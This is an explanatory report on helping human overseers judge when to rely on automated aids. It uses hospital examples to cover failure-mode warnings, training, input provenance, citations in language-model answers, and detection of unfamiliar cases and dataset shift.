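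*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) found that explaining why an automated aid might err can increase people's trust in it and their reliance on it, even when neither is warranted. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

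This makes sense because an unexplained error may mean that the aid is bad at everything, while an error with a known cause seems less worrying, since the cause may be absent from the next slide. That reasoning is sound if people can tell which slides have the cause. A radiologist who learns that the software is less accurate on portable scans can put more trust in its answers on ordinary ones. But if the hospital tells her that "the software can make mistakes because medical images vary," that could excuse any error, so it doesn't help her identify wrong answers. Judging by the students' example, it could still make her accept more of the software's answers.

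A larger recent experiment also found higher trust among people who had learned about a system's limits, though the cause is less clear. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 people to represent the British population and gave each person one of five introductions to an AI that assesses skin lesions. Each person then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted each of 15 predictions. The fullest introduction included an example where the AI was confident, one where it wasn't, and a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

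People who got this introduction gave an average trust rating of about 73, compared with 67 for people who got neither examples nor the warning. People who saw the same two examples without the warning gave an average of about 71, which is not significantly different from 73, so the examples may account for most of the higher trust. The ratings show no sign that admitting the fault lowered trust.

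The researchers also asked whether the warning brought trust closer to the level the AI warranted. They compared people's trust ratings with six benchmarks, including the share of correct predictions among the cases each person saw. On three of the six, the people with the fullest introduction differed significantly from those with the least information. This result is hard to interpret, because if people trust a system too little, anything that raises their trust on every case will bring their average rating closer to the benchmark, even if they get no better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

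Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the benchmarks, and the introductions added about 3%. However, the AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so the benchmarks differed too, and the distances would have varied from set to set even if everyone had given the same rating. The gap nearly disappears for the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions added 5.4%.

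Nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so it provides no direct evidence about decisions. In the bird task, the warnings changed people's answers about woodpeckers but not their stated trust. Ratings could also change while decisions stay the same, so a hospital that wants to know whether a warning works has to look at which answers people accept.

### When seeing errors puts people off

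Some training programs show people a system's mistakes to make them more careful. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested a version of this with 234 people. The task was again to spot fake hotel reviews, with help from an AI that judged eight of every ten correctly. For each review, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer.

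Between the first ten reviews and the last ten, three of the four groups practiced on eight more. They corrected the highlights, judged whether the AI's answer was right, and then learned whether it was. A control group worked on the same eight reviews without feedback. The researchers expected the practice to help people judge when to rely on the AI.

| Average across the three practice groups | Before practice | After practice |
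|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the practice, people followed less of the AI's good advice but were no better at resisting its bad advice. The drop was largest in the group that began with the AI's errors, which switched to correct advice 43% of the time before the practice and 29% after.

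The decline is a warning sign rather than a firm result, because the four groups, including the control group, did not differ significantly in how much they changed. Something other than the practice may have caused it. Fatigue is a plausible cause, since the session averaged 51 minutes instead of the planned 30. The practice also made the AI seem less accurate than it was, because the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. Anyone who took the practice at face value had a good reason to rely on the AI less.

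The practice also didn't give people a condition to watch for, because the researchers chose at random whether the AI would be right on a practice review. Participants could learn that the AI makes mistakes, but probably not when. This fits with what Dzindolet's students did. People seem to lose trust in the whole system after an unexplained error but in only part of it after an explained one, though neither experiment compared the two kinds of error in this way. A hospital should aim for what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that attaches to one function of a machine.

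A hospital that shows its radiologists 20 bad readings should therefore tell them if all 20 came from the portable scanner, and how many readings it went through to find them. He and colleagues recommend against showing people the system's weaknesses first. In the group that began with the AI's successes, 14 people were right on at least 80% of the last ten reviews without agreeing with the AI every time, compared with nine in each of the other practice groups and 11 in the control group. These differences are too small to prove that this order works better, but starting with what the system does well takes no extra effort.

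### Telling people once or at every case

The hospital could teach its radiologists about portable scans before they start using the software, print the warning on each portable scan, or do both. Mozannar and colleagues, who built the IntegrAI method for finding regions where people rely on an AI wrongly, tested all three options. In their main experiment, people decided whether a blurred street photograph contained a traffic light. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment tests what failure information adds to a confidence score.

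The training consisted of short lessons, each about one region. A participant judged an example and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the region, such as highways at night, and advice to use or ignore the AI there. They could also look through more photographs from the region. At the end they repeated any lesson whose example they had got wrong. The case messages gave the same descriptions and advice beside each new photograph that fell in one of the regions. In a second experiment, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo.

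| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Seconds per photo | Exam questions: correct | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| AI alone | 79.0% | n/a | 72.9% | n/a |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| With AI and training | 82.6% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| With AI and case messages | 81.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 29.5 |
| With AI, training and case messages | 79.9% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 22.9 |

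On traffic lights, training alone was the only condition that produced a significant gain over having the AI with neither training nor case messages. But the averages for training and case messages are 1.2 points apart, and each is uncertain by more than that, so this result doesn't show that training is better. The difference in speed is clearer. Trained people took about six seconds per photograph, while people who read messages took almost nine.

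Before they began, people in the "person with AI" condition read a summary of the AI that listed groups of cases where it did better or worse than average. They still did no better than people working alone. Reading such a list once may not be enough, and people may need to practice on examples to remember it. The hospital should therefore not expect much from a page in the user manual that lists the AI's weaknesses.

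On exam questions, neither method helped. People who saw case messages were about five percentage points less accurate than people who had the AI without them, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One likely reason is that people working alone were right on only 53% of the questions, so ignoring the AI would help them only on topics where it was right less than about half the time. The messages were also poor. One advised people to ignore the AI's answer because it was often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics." A reader can't tell from this what the AI is good at or why a given question is risky.

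Training might work better if people had to find the rule themselves, since they might remember it longer. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with 150 online workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they could answer themselves or press a button to let a simulated AI answer. The AI's failures followed a very simple pattern, because it was either always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics.

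Fifty of the workers first studied nine examples chosen to represent these topics and wrote down a lesson after each. Only 25 drew the right lessons. Many of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. On the test that followed, the workers with accurate lessons scored 62.8 out of 100 and the others scored 53.5. Some of that gap may exist because careful workers both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly. The taught workers as a group scored 58.2, compared with 57.6 for another 50 workers who had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

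Even an accurate rule didn't guarantee good decisions. Workers with accurate lessons scored 53 on the questions they gave to the AI, although their own lessons were on the screen the whole time. They would have scored about 47 by choosing those questions at random, and 100 by following their lessons and letting the AI answer only on the topics it always got right.

Stating the rule is therefore safer than letting people infer it, and having the software apply it is safer still. People then don't have to remember the warning or work out whether it applies, and they spend extra time on only 200 scans in 1,000. If the software can't detect the condition, for instance a type of implant that isn't in the patient's record, training is the only option, and it should include practice in recognizing the implant.

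Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so they don't show how long the effects of training last. A radiologist may go weeks without seeing the implant she learned about. She would also need new training whenever an update changed the software's weaknesses, whereas the hospital could change a printed warning overnight. But she may stop reading a warning she has seen 500 times, and an experiment with 20 photographs can't measure that either.

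### When a true warning does harm

Suppose the portable images are so poor that the radiologist, working alone, is right on only 65% of them. The software is still right on 70%, so the warning that it is wrong about three times in ten is true. If she responds to the warning by reading all 200 portable scans herself, she gets 130 right instead of 140. The total is then 760 + 130 = 890 correct, compared with 900 if she had accepted every answer from the software.

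The warning gives the software's accuracy on these scans, but she has to judge her own accuracy herself, and she may well get it wrong. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment estimated that the AI was right on about six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight. They thought their own final answers were right slightly more often than the AI's, but they were right on 64% of reviews. People who make this mistake will take any warning about the AI's weaknesses as a reason to prefer their own judgment.

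The hospital can prevent this by testing its radiologists on the same portable scans it uses to test the software. It should look at individual results as well as the average, since an experienced chest radiologist might be right on 85% of these scans and a trainee on 65%. "Read the image yourself" would be good advice for the experienced radiologist but bad advice for the trainee.

When the radiologist is less accurate than the software, the warning should direct her to a better source of information. Suppose a CT gives the right answer on 95% of these patients. Ordering one for all 200 would bring the total correct to 760 + 190 = 950, but it would be expensive and add a lot of radiation. She could instead read each portable scan and order a CT only if she disagrees with the software. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, they will agree on 112 of the 200 scans and be right on 91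 of those. The other 88 patients get a CT, which is right for about 84 of them. The total is then about 935, with fewer than half as many CTs.

Under this rule, a radiologist improves the result even if she is less accurate than the software, because her disagreement shows which answers to investigate. The gain will be smaller if the two tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when an image is blurred. The hospital can check for this by counting how many test scans both get wrong.

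## Showing where the inputs came from

A warning about portable scans applies to every scan from a portable machine. But a system can also go wrong on a single case because of the data it received, such as yesterday's blood test or a number the software filled in because nobody had measured it. For these errors, an overseer needs to know where the data behind that answer came from (its input provenance).

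### What the record holds

Suppose a hospital ward uses software to estimate the risk that a patient will need intensive care within a day. The software uses the patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen level, breathing rate and two blood tests. The tests measure lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys are failing. At 10:00, one patient's estimated risk is 8%. A full record for that estimate might look like this.

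| Part of the record | Entry for this score |
|---|---|
| Source of each value | Bedside monitor, laboratory, nurse's chart |
| Time of each measurement | Monitor readings 09:58; lactate 01:00; creatinine 08:00 yesterday |
| Transformations | Blood pressure is the average of three readings |
| Missing or estimated values | No breathing rate on file; the software used 18, the ward average |
| Disagreement between sources | None: heart rate is 96 on the monitor and 98 on the chart |
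| Who could have altered it | Ward staff can edit the chart but not the laboratory results |

The time shown for an input should be when somebody took the measurement, not when the value reached the computer. A laboratory result that arrives at 09:50 looks recent even if a nurse drew the blood at 01:00. A second source for the same value can expose a bad reading, as the 737 MAX's unused second sensor could have done.

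### Two old blood tests and a guess

Five of the eight inputs are current, two are stale and one is an estimate. To find out whether this matters, the software can recompute the score with other values the patient might plausibly have now. Suppose the score works like this, with invented weights:

risk = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where *z* = −5.4 + 0.5 × lactate + 0.6 × creatinine + 0.1 × breathing rate

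The −5.4 includes the contribution of the five current inputs. In each of the first three rows below, only one input changes.

| Input | Value used | Plausible values now | Risk across those values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.2, nine hours old | 1.0 to 4.0 | 8% to 27% |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.0, 26 hours old | 0.8 to 2.0 | 7% to 14% |
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 18, estimated | 12 to 28 | 5% to 20% |
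| All three together | | | 4% to 65% |

If the ward calls the intensive care team at 15%, either the lactate or the breathing rate could change the decision on its own, but the creatinine could not. As with the sepsis model, a confidence score computed from the same inputs would probably not reveal the problem.

The hospital can take the plausible values from its own records of how much lactate changed over nine hours in earlier patients. The range from 4% to 65% is harder to interpret, because three unrelated inputs would be very unlikely to all be at their extremes, but a patient who is getting worse may well breathe faster while their lactate rises. The software should therefore use combinations that occurred in real patients.

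The nurse doesn't need to see all this. A useful display would read, "Risk 8%, but it could be above 15%. No breathing rate on file, and the lactate is nine hours old. Count breaths now." The rest of the record can go behind a link.

Counting breaths takes a minute. If she counts 28, the risk rises to 20%, and it stays above 15% even at the lowest plausible values for both blood tests, so she can call the team at once. If she counts 14, the risk falls to 6%, but a lactate of 4.0 would still bring it to 20%, so she needs a new blood test before she can rely on the low score.

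### Zeros in a child-welfare score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what overseers did when a real system's inputs were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. A tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative records. During the period studied, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the inputs, so the workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

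The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The fault became known only some time after the county introduced the tool, so the workers evidently found their own reasons to doubt the scores. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes this to their access to the correct information in the county's data systems.

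That explanation is plausible, but the workers had also heard the call. Someone who has just listened to a frightening account might reject a low score without opening any records. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the study provides less evidence about how people handle large errors.

The tool existed because the records contain hundreds of items, too many for a worker to review on every call. A short provenance note could have shown workers where to look. If a failed lookup of earlier referrals appears as a zero, it looks like a clean history, but a worker who sees "earlier referrals: lookup failed" knows to open that file. Software should never store a failed lookup the same way as a true zero.

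### Telling people about the training data

Developers can also disclose where a model's training data came from, but this describes the model rather than the present case. On the ward, the disclosure would be the same whether a nurse had counted the patient's breaths or the software had estimated them, so staff couldn't use it to tell which input to doubt.

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults questions about pictures, such as which of two similar animals a photograph showed or which of two crowds was larger. Some questions came with a model's recommendation, and some of those also came with four short videos describing the training data, the model's design, its accuracy on similar pictures, and its output for that question.

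People agreed with the recommendation more often when they had to watch the videos than when they saw only the recommendation. Agreement rose by 3.7 percentage points for animals, which was not significant, and by a significant 8 points for crowds. But the videos did not make people more accurate when the recommendation was wrong. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy by about 36 points on both tasks compared with no recommendation.

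People who had watched the training-data video also agreed more with wrong recommendations that showed no obvious sign of trouble. This doesn't prove that the video misled them, because they had either been required to watch all four videos or had chosen which to watch. But together, the videos seem to have made people more inclined to accept the system's recommendations.

Disclosing what a system was trained on is probably more useful to the hospital's buyers than to its nurses. A buyer who learns that the developers had no data from portable scanners can test the system on those scans before paying for it. A nurse can use the same fact only if somebody first compares her patient with the training data, and even a correctly recorded value may be unlike anything in that data.

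### Whether people open the sources

For a language model, the nearest thing to a provenance record is usually a list of links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how links affect people's decisions. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional model that was right half the time. The response came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to real and relevant pages, or with both the explanation and the links.

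| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which few of the displays in earlier sections did. Adding an explanation removed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers. Even in the best condition, people still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

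Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Opening links probably helped, but the people who did so may also have been more careful to begin with.

People often check few of the references they are given. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any chatbot it tested. Users were mostly satisfied, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

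People check the evidence much more when it is already on the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight public claims. Each verdict appeared beside two documents, which participants could open with one click without leaving the page. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim. Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than the AI's explanation, verdict or confidence.

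These participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The two experiments can't be compared directly, though these results look far better than those for links. Everyone in the fact-checking study had the evidence, so the study doesn't show how much the evidence reduced errors. Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of using the verdict, which was easy to choose because they wouldn't have to do the research.

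Explanations reduced checking here too. Of the people who saw only the verdict and its confidence, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also got a written explanation. The explanations did not increase acceptance of wrong verdicts, perhaps because they pointed to passages that readers could look up. Designers who want people to read the evidence should put it on the same screen and keep any summary short.

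### Citations that don't support the answer

If most people don't open citations, bad ones may raise trust nearly as much as good ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some people got random citations from other people's questions instead of real ones. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than real ones did. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

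Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. So even a glance at the address seems to protect people from an irrelevant source, though it wouldn't reveal that a relevant page contradicts the answer.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found, in an experiment with 4,927 Americans, that references raised trust in AI search results by about the same amount whether they were valid or were broken or invented. The increase was larger for people without a college degree. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they prompted some checking as well as unearned trust.

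Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, directly compared displaying sources with displaying confidence. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. In the wrong version of the drug answer, the starting dose was five times too high. People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three topics, they rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63.

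People who saw source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more than those who saw its confidence as a percentage, but the difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. The experiment used screenshots, so participants couldn't open the sources, and it measured only the effect of seeing the icons. A hospital shouldn't count source icons as provenance unless people can open them.

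### Showing contradictions

Contradictions may be easier to use than links because a reader can notice them without leaving the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the answer to whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil was "yes", but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't.

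This gap of almost 14 points is larger than the 10-point drop from adding links. But the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways, and nobody pointed them out. The result doesn't show that contradictions work better than sources, or what would happen if software highlighted the contradictions. Looking for contradictions also wouldn't reveal a wrong answer that is consistent throughout.

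*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model's answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims and points the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit text the model had written, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less when using PaperTrail, but they didn't change its text any more than they did with ordinary citations. Checking the claims took a lot of effort on a cluttered screen with limited time, so they kept most of what the model had written.

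### What a good record can't guarantee

A provenance record only helps with errors that come from the inputs. A model can cite the right drug leaflet and still misread the dose, and the ward's score could be badly wrong even with eight fresh measurements if its weights were wrong.

The record can also be incomplete. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes that the pages a search-enabled model visits differ from the pages it cites, so its citations don't fully show what it retrieved. A log written by the software that fetches the pages is safer than a list written by the model, which can invent a link. Several people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* had already come across chatbot links that were fake or didn't open.

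People can forge records too. A digital signature can show that a value came from the laboratory's computer and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the nurse labeled the blood with the right patient's name. On the web, the cited page may itself have been written by another AI, so *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited the pages cited by four AI search engines.

Checking also takes time. In the experiment with links, people spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. At that rate, an overseer with thirty cases would need an extra half hour to open a source for each one. This is a good reason to flag only the inputs that could change the decision, as with the breathing rate on the ward.

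### Inputs the overseer can check

Knowing where an input came from is more useful than a confidence score when the overseer can verify the input independently. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* illustrates this with a puzzle experiment in which 210 people read conversations where a person told an AI which piece to place. They judged from that person's point of view whether the AI had picked the right piece, usually without seeing the board.

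| What the AI's message contained | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual wording | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| A precise description of the piece it had placed | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| That description, plus doubts based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

The description let people reject more of the wrong moves and almost no more of the right ones, because they could compare the piece with the instruction. Adding the model's doubts made them reject many right moves as well, because the doubts were badly placed. When the researchers used the correct answers to attach doubts only to wrong moves, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36.4%. A very good confidence score would therefore be worth adding, but the model in this experiment didn't have one.

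The nurse is in a similar position, since she can count the patient's breaths. But if a doctor is reviewing the same score from another building and can't reach the ward, a note that the breathing rate is missing only makes her uneasy, and the range from 5% to 20% is more useful to her. Including the ward's phone number makes the note useful again.

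## Detecting unfamiliar cases and warning about them

A nurse can check how old a blood test is, but she can't easily tell whether the developers ever tested their software on a patient like hers, even with a list of known failure modes. Software can compare each new case with the cases it was built on and flag any new case that looks different. This could catch an implant released last month, before anyone has counted how often the software misreads it.

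Researchers call an unfamiliar case out-of-distribution. Even strong systems can answer confidently when given one. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that passed mock versions of a British certification exam. When shown a synthetic X-ray containing an apple-shaped object, the model confidently called the object a prosthesis. Few systems guard against this. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveyed 101 studies of medical imaging models that classify an image by comparing it with typical examples. Only four explicitly detected or rejected unknown inputs.

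### Three ways the cases can change

Distribution shift can mean a change in the inputs, in how common each outcome is, or in the relation between the two. A hospital can detect some of these changes without finding out which of the software's answers were right.

| What changes | Example on chest scans | Can the hospital see it without the right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | More scans come from portable machines | Usually, by comparing images |
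| How common each outcome is (label shift) | A new trauma unit brings in more collapsed lungs | Often, from how frequently the software reports one |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes (concept shift) | Doctors begin to count very small air pockets as a pneumothorax | Not if the images look the same as before |

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) gives formulas for the first two. Let *x* be the image, *y* the right answer, *p* the old distribution and *q* the new one. Under covariate shift, *q*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*), so the mix of images changes but the probability of each answer for a given image does not. Under label shift, *q*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*), so more patients may be ill, but the illness looks the same.

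Babic and colleagues give a blood glucose monitor as an example of covariate shift. Its developers might train it on obese younger men, but older men who are not obese might use it. Even if diabetes were equally common in both groups, the monitor's input data would be quite different. Chest X-ray models have a similar problem. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which describes a software library for these models, notes that models trained on one small dataset commonly do poorly on another. In one of its examples, the first dataset has only images taken from the front and the second has only images taken from the back. This resembles the hospital's problem, because radiographers usually take portable scans from the front.

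Label shift can show up in the software's own answers. For example, a program might find 80% of collapsed lungs and wrongly report one on 5% of other scans. If 10% of patients have a collapsed lung, it reports one on 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% of scans. If the reports climb to 20%, the same equation gives a 20% share of patients with a collapsed lung. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows that this kind of inference works under fairly weak assumptions, including that collapsed lungs look the way they did before. If a new scanner had raised the program's false reports from 5% to about 13%, the total would also be 20%, even though collapsed lungs were no more common.

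Concept shift is the hardest to notice. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained on COVID-19 patients before there was a vaccine. Once most people had been vaccinated, the model would dangerously overestimate their risk of death, even for patients whose scans looked just like those it was trained on. The hospital can detect this only by comparing the model's predictions with patients' outcomes.

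### Checking one scan at a time

A common detector measures how far a new case lies from the training examples inside the model. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the method before criticizing it. On chest scans it would work like this:

1. Run the training images through the software. For each one, record the numbers the network computes just before it gives an answer. These numbers, called features, are the network's internal representation of the image.
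2. Average the features of all the training images that show a pneumothorax, and do the same for those that don't. This gives a center for each answer. Also measure how much the features vary around the centers.
3. Compute the features of the new scan and its distance from the nearest center. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training images hardly vary.
4. Flag the scan if the distance is above a threshold. Developers often choose one that 95% of familiar images fall below.

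The distance in step 3 is the Mahalanobis distance, and its square is

*D*²(*x*) = min<sub>c</sub> (*e*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>c</sub>) Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*e*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

where *e*(*x*) is the list of features, *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the center for answer *c*, and Σ describes how the features vary. Suppose there were only two features, unrelated to each other, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The centers are at (2, 1) and (7, 1), and the new scan is at (4, 2.5). Its squared distance from the nearer center is (2/1)² + (1.5/0.5)² = 13. With two bell-shaped features, 95% of familiar scans would be below about 6, so the software flags this one. Most of the distance comes from the second feature. The scan is only 1.5 away from the center there, but training images rarely differ by that much.

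In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tried this detector on three health models, setting the threshold to pass 95% of familiar cases.

| Model | Unfamiliar data | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | Unfamiliar cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Photographs of faces | 92% | No right answer | 100% |
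| Skin lesions | Lesions from another collection | 92% | 74% | 10% |
| Lung sounds | Recordings from another stethoscope | 79% | 2% | 46% |
| Parkinson's disease | Healthy people imitating patients | 82% | 27% | 98% |

The detector is very good at catching input that doesn't belong. Flagging such input would be useful, because the skin model had diagnosed every face as a vascular lesion. Such mix-ups do happen. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that even chest X-rays can end up among the retina photographs in an eye-screening program, and suggests that separating them may be relatively easy.

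Data of the same kind from a different source are harder to detect. The detector flagged only 10% of lesions from the other collection, compared with the 5% of familiar images it flags by design. It also missed over half of the stethoscope recordings, on which the model was almost always wrong. A scan from a new portable machine resembles these cases much more than it resembles a photograph of a face.

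### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues explain why the detector can miss so many unfamiliar cases. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the network had never learned one and placed the dogs among the cats.

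The model's confidence doesn't solve this, since it is computed from the same features. Across 14 image models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. They also raised false alarms on familiar photographs with several objects, because the model's confidence was split among them. Detection improved only slowly as models got bigger. Even in the largest model, which was trained on images from across the internet, the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped enough that the error on a hard test was more than 5%, whichever detector the researchers used.

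Developers usually want a model that gives the same answer whichever scanner took the image. The better they succeed, the less the model's answers and confidence reveal about the scanner, and the harder it is to use them to detect an unfamiliar one.

A developer could also train the model with an extra answer, "anything else." Li and colleagues found that this works only if the training examples for that answer resemble the unfamiliar cases that turn up later. A model that had learned "anything else" from cups and skyscrapers gave that answer for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice. The hospital should therefore identify portable scans from the image file, which already names the scanner, and use a general detector for conditions that nobody has listed.

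### Testing a month of scans

A batch test compares many recent scans with a reference set from when the hospital approved the software, so it can pick up a change that is too small to notice on any one scan. Rabanser and colleagues compared several such tests. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, combined two of them:

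1. Take up to 2,000 reference scans and the latest 500. Nobody has to know the right answers.
2. Run the software on both sets. For each possible answer, find the score at which the two sets differ most in the share of scans below it. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
3. Run both sets through a separate image network and compare the features. Add the average similarity within the reference set to the average similarity within the recent set, then subtract twice the average similarity between the sets. The result is the squared maximum mean discrepancy.
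4. Pool the scans and split them at random many times. If random splits rarely give a discrepancy this large, the features have changed.
5. Report a shift if any of the tests is significant, after dividing the usual 5% level by the number of tests.

Suppose 85% of the reference scans but only 75% of the recent ones have a pneumothorax score below 0.2, and this gap of 10 percentage points is the largest at any score cutoff. There are three tests, one for each of the two possible answers and one for the features, so each must be significant at about 1.7%. With 500 recent scans, the gap must be nearly 8 points, so the test detects a shift. With only 100, it would have to be about 16 points, and the test would miss the same change.

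The two comparisons detect different kinds of shift. In mammography, with 250 recent exams, comparing outputs detected a changed mix of scanners only 25% of the time, while comparing features from trained networks detected it at least 80% of the time. When the disease became more or less common, comparing features worked less than half the time, and comparing outputs did much better. The combined test detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time with 1,000 images. When nothing had changed, it usually raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a hospital running it weekly should expect two or three false alarms a year.

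The method can also help identify what changed. It estimates how common the disease now is, resamples the reference scans to match, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the cause is prevalence, and if it remains, the images themselves have changed. With 500 images, this identified the cause correctly about 85% of the time for changes in prevalence and 89% for changes in scanner. Recalibrating the score suits a change in prevalence, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that it can do harm if the cause is a new scanner, so the hospital needs to know which has changed.

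A batch test can't identify which scans are unfamiliar, so its result is of little use to a radiologist reading one image and should go to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers still have to find out whether accuracy has dropped. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second program to tell recent cases from old ones, then checking the software's answers on the cases that this program most confidently identifies as recent. The hospital might then need correct answers for 50 scans instead of 500.

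### Unfamiliar answers that are right, and familiar ones that are wrong

Suppose the hospital's per-case detector flags 80% of the 200 portable scans and 10% of the 800 ordinary ones. That makes 160 + 80 = 240 flags, two thirds of them on portable scans. The software is right on 70% of portable scans and 95% of ordinary ones. If the detector is no more likely to flag a scan that the software gets wrong than another of the same kind, the 1,000 scans divide like this:

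| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 188 | 52 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 712 | 48 | 760 |

Most flagged answers are right, and nearly half of the errors are not flagged. Even a detector that flagged every portable scan and nothing else would mostly flag correct answers.

Researchers in other fields have also found that unfamiliar cases do not always reduce accuracy. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) notes that a robust model can correctly classify tissue images unlike its training data, so it treats only the misclassified ones as cases a detector should flag. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combined human and AI forecasts with a formula fitted on some topics, then tested it on a new one. For some new topics, the formula lost little or no accuracy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for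 Harmful Covariate Shift* tries to detect only the shifts that reduce accuracy. It trains several models to agree on the old data but disagree on the new data. If they can easily disagree, the old data did not determine how to answer the new cases, and accuracy may fall.
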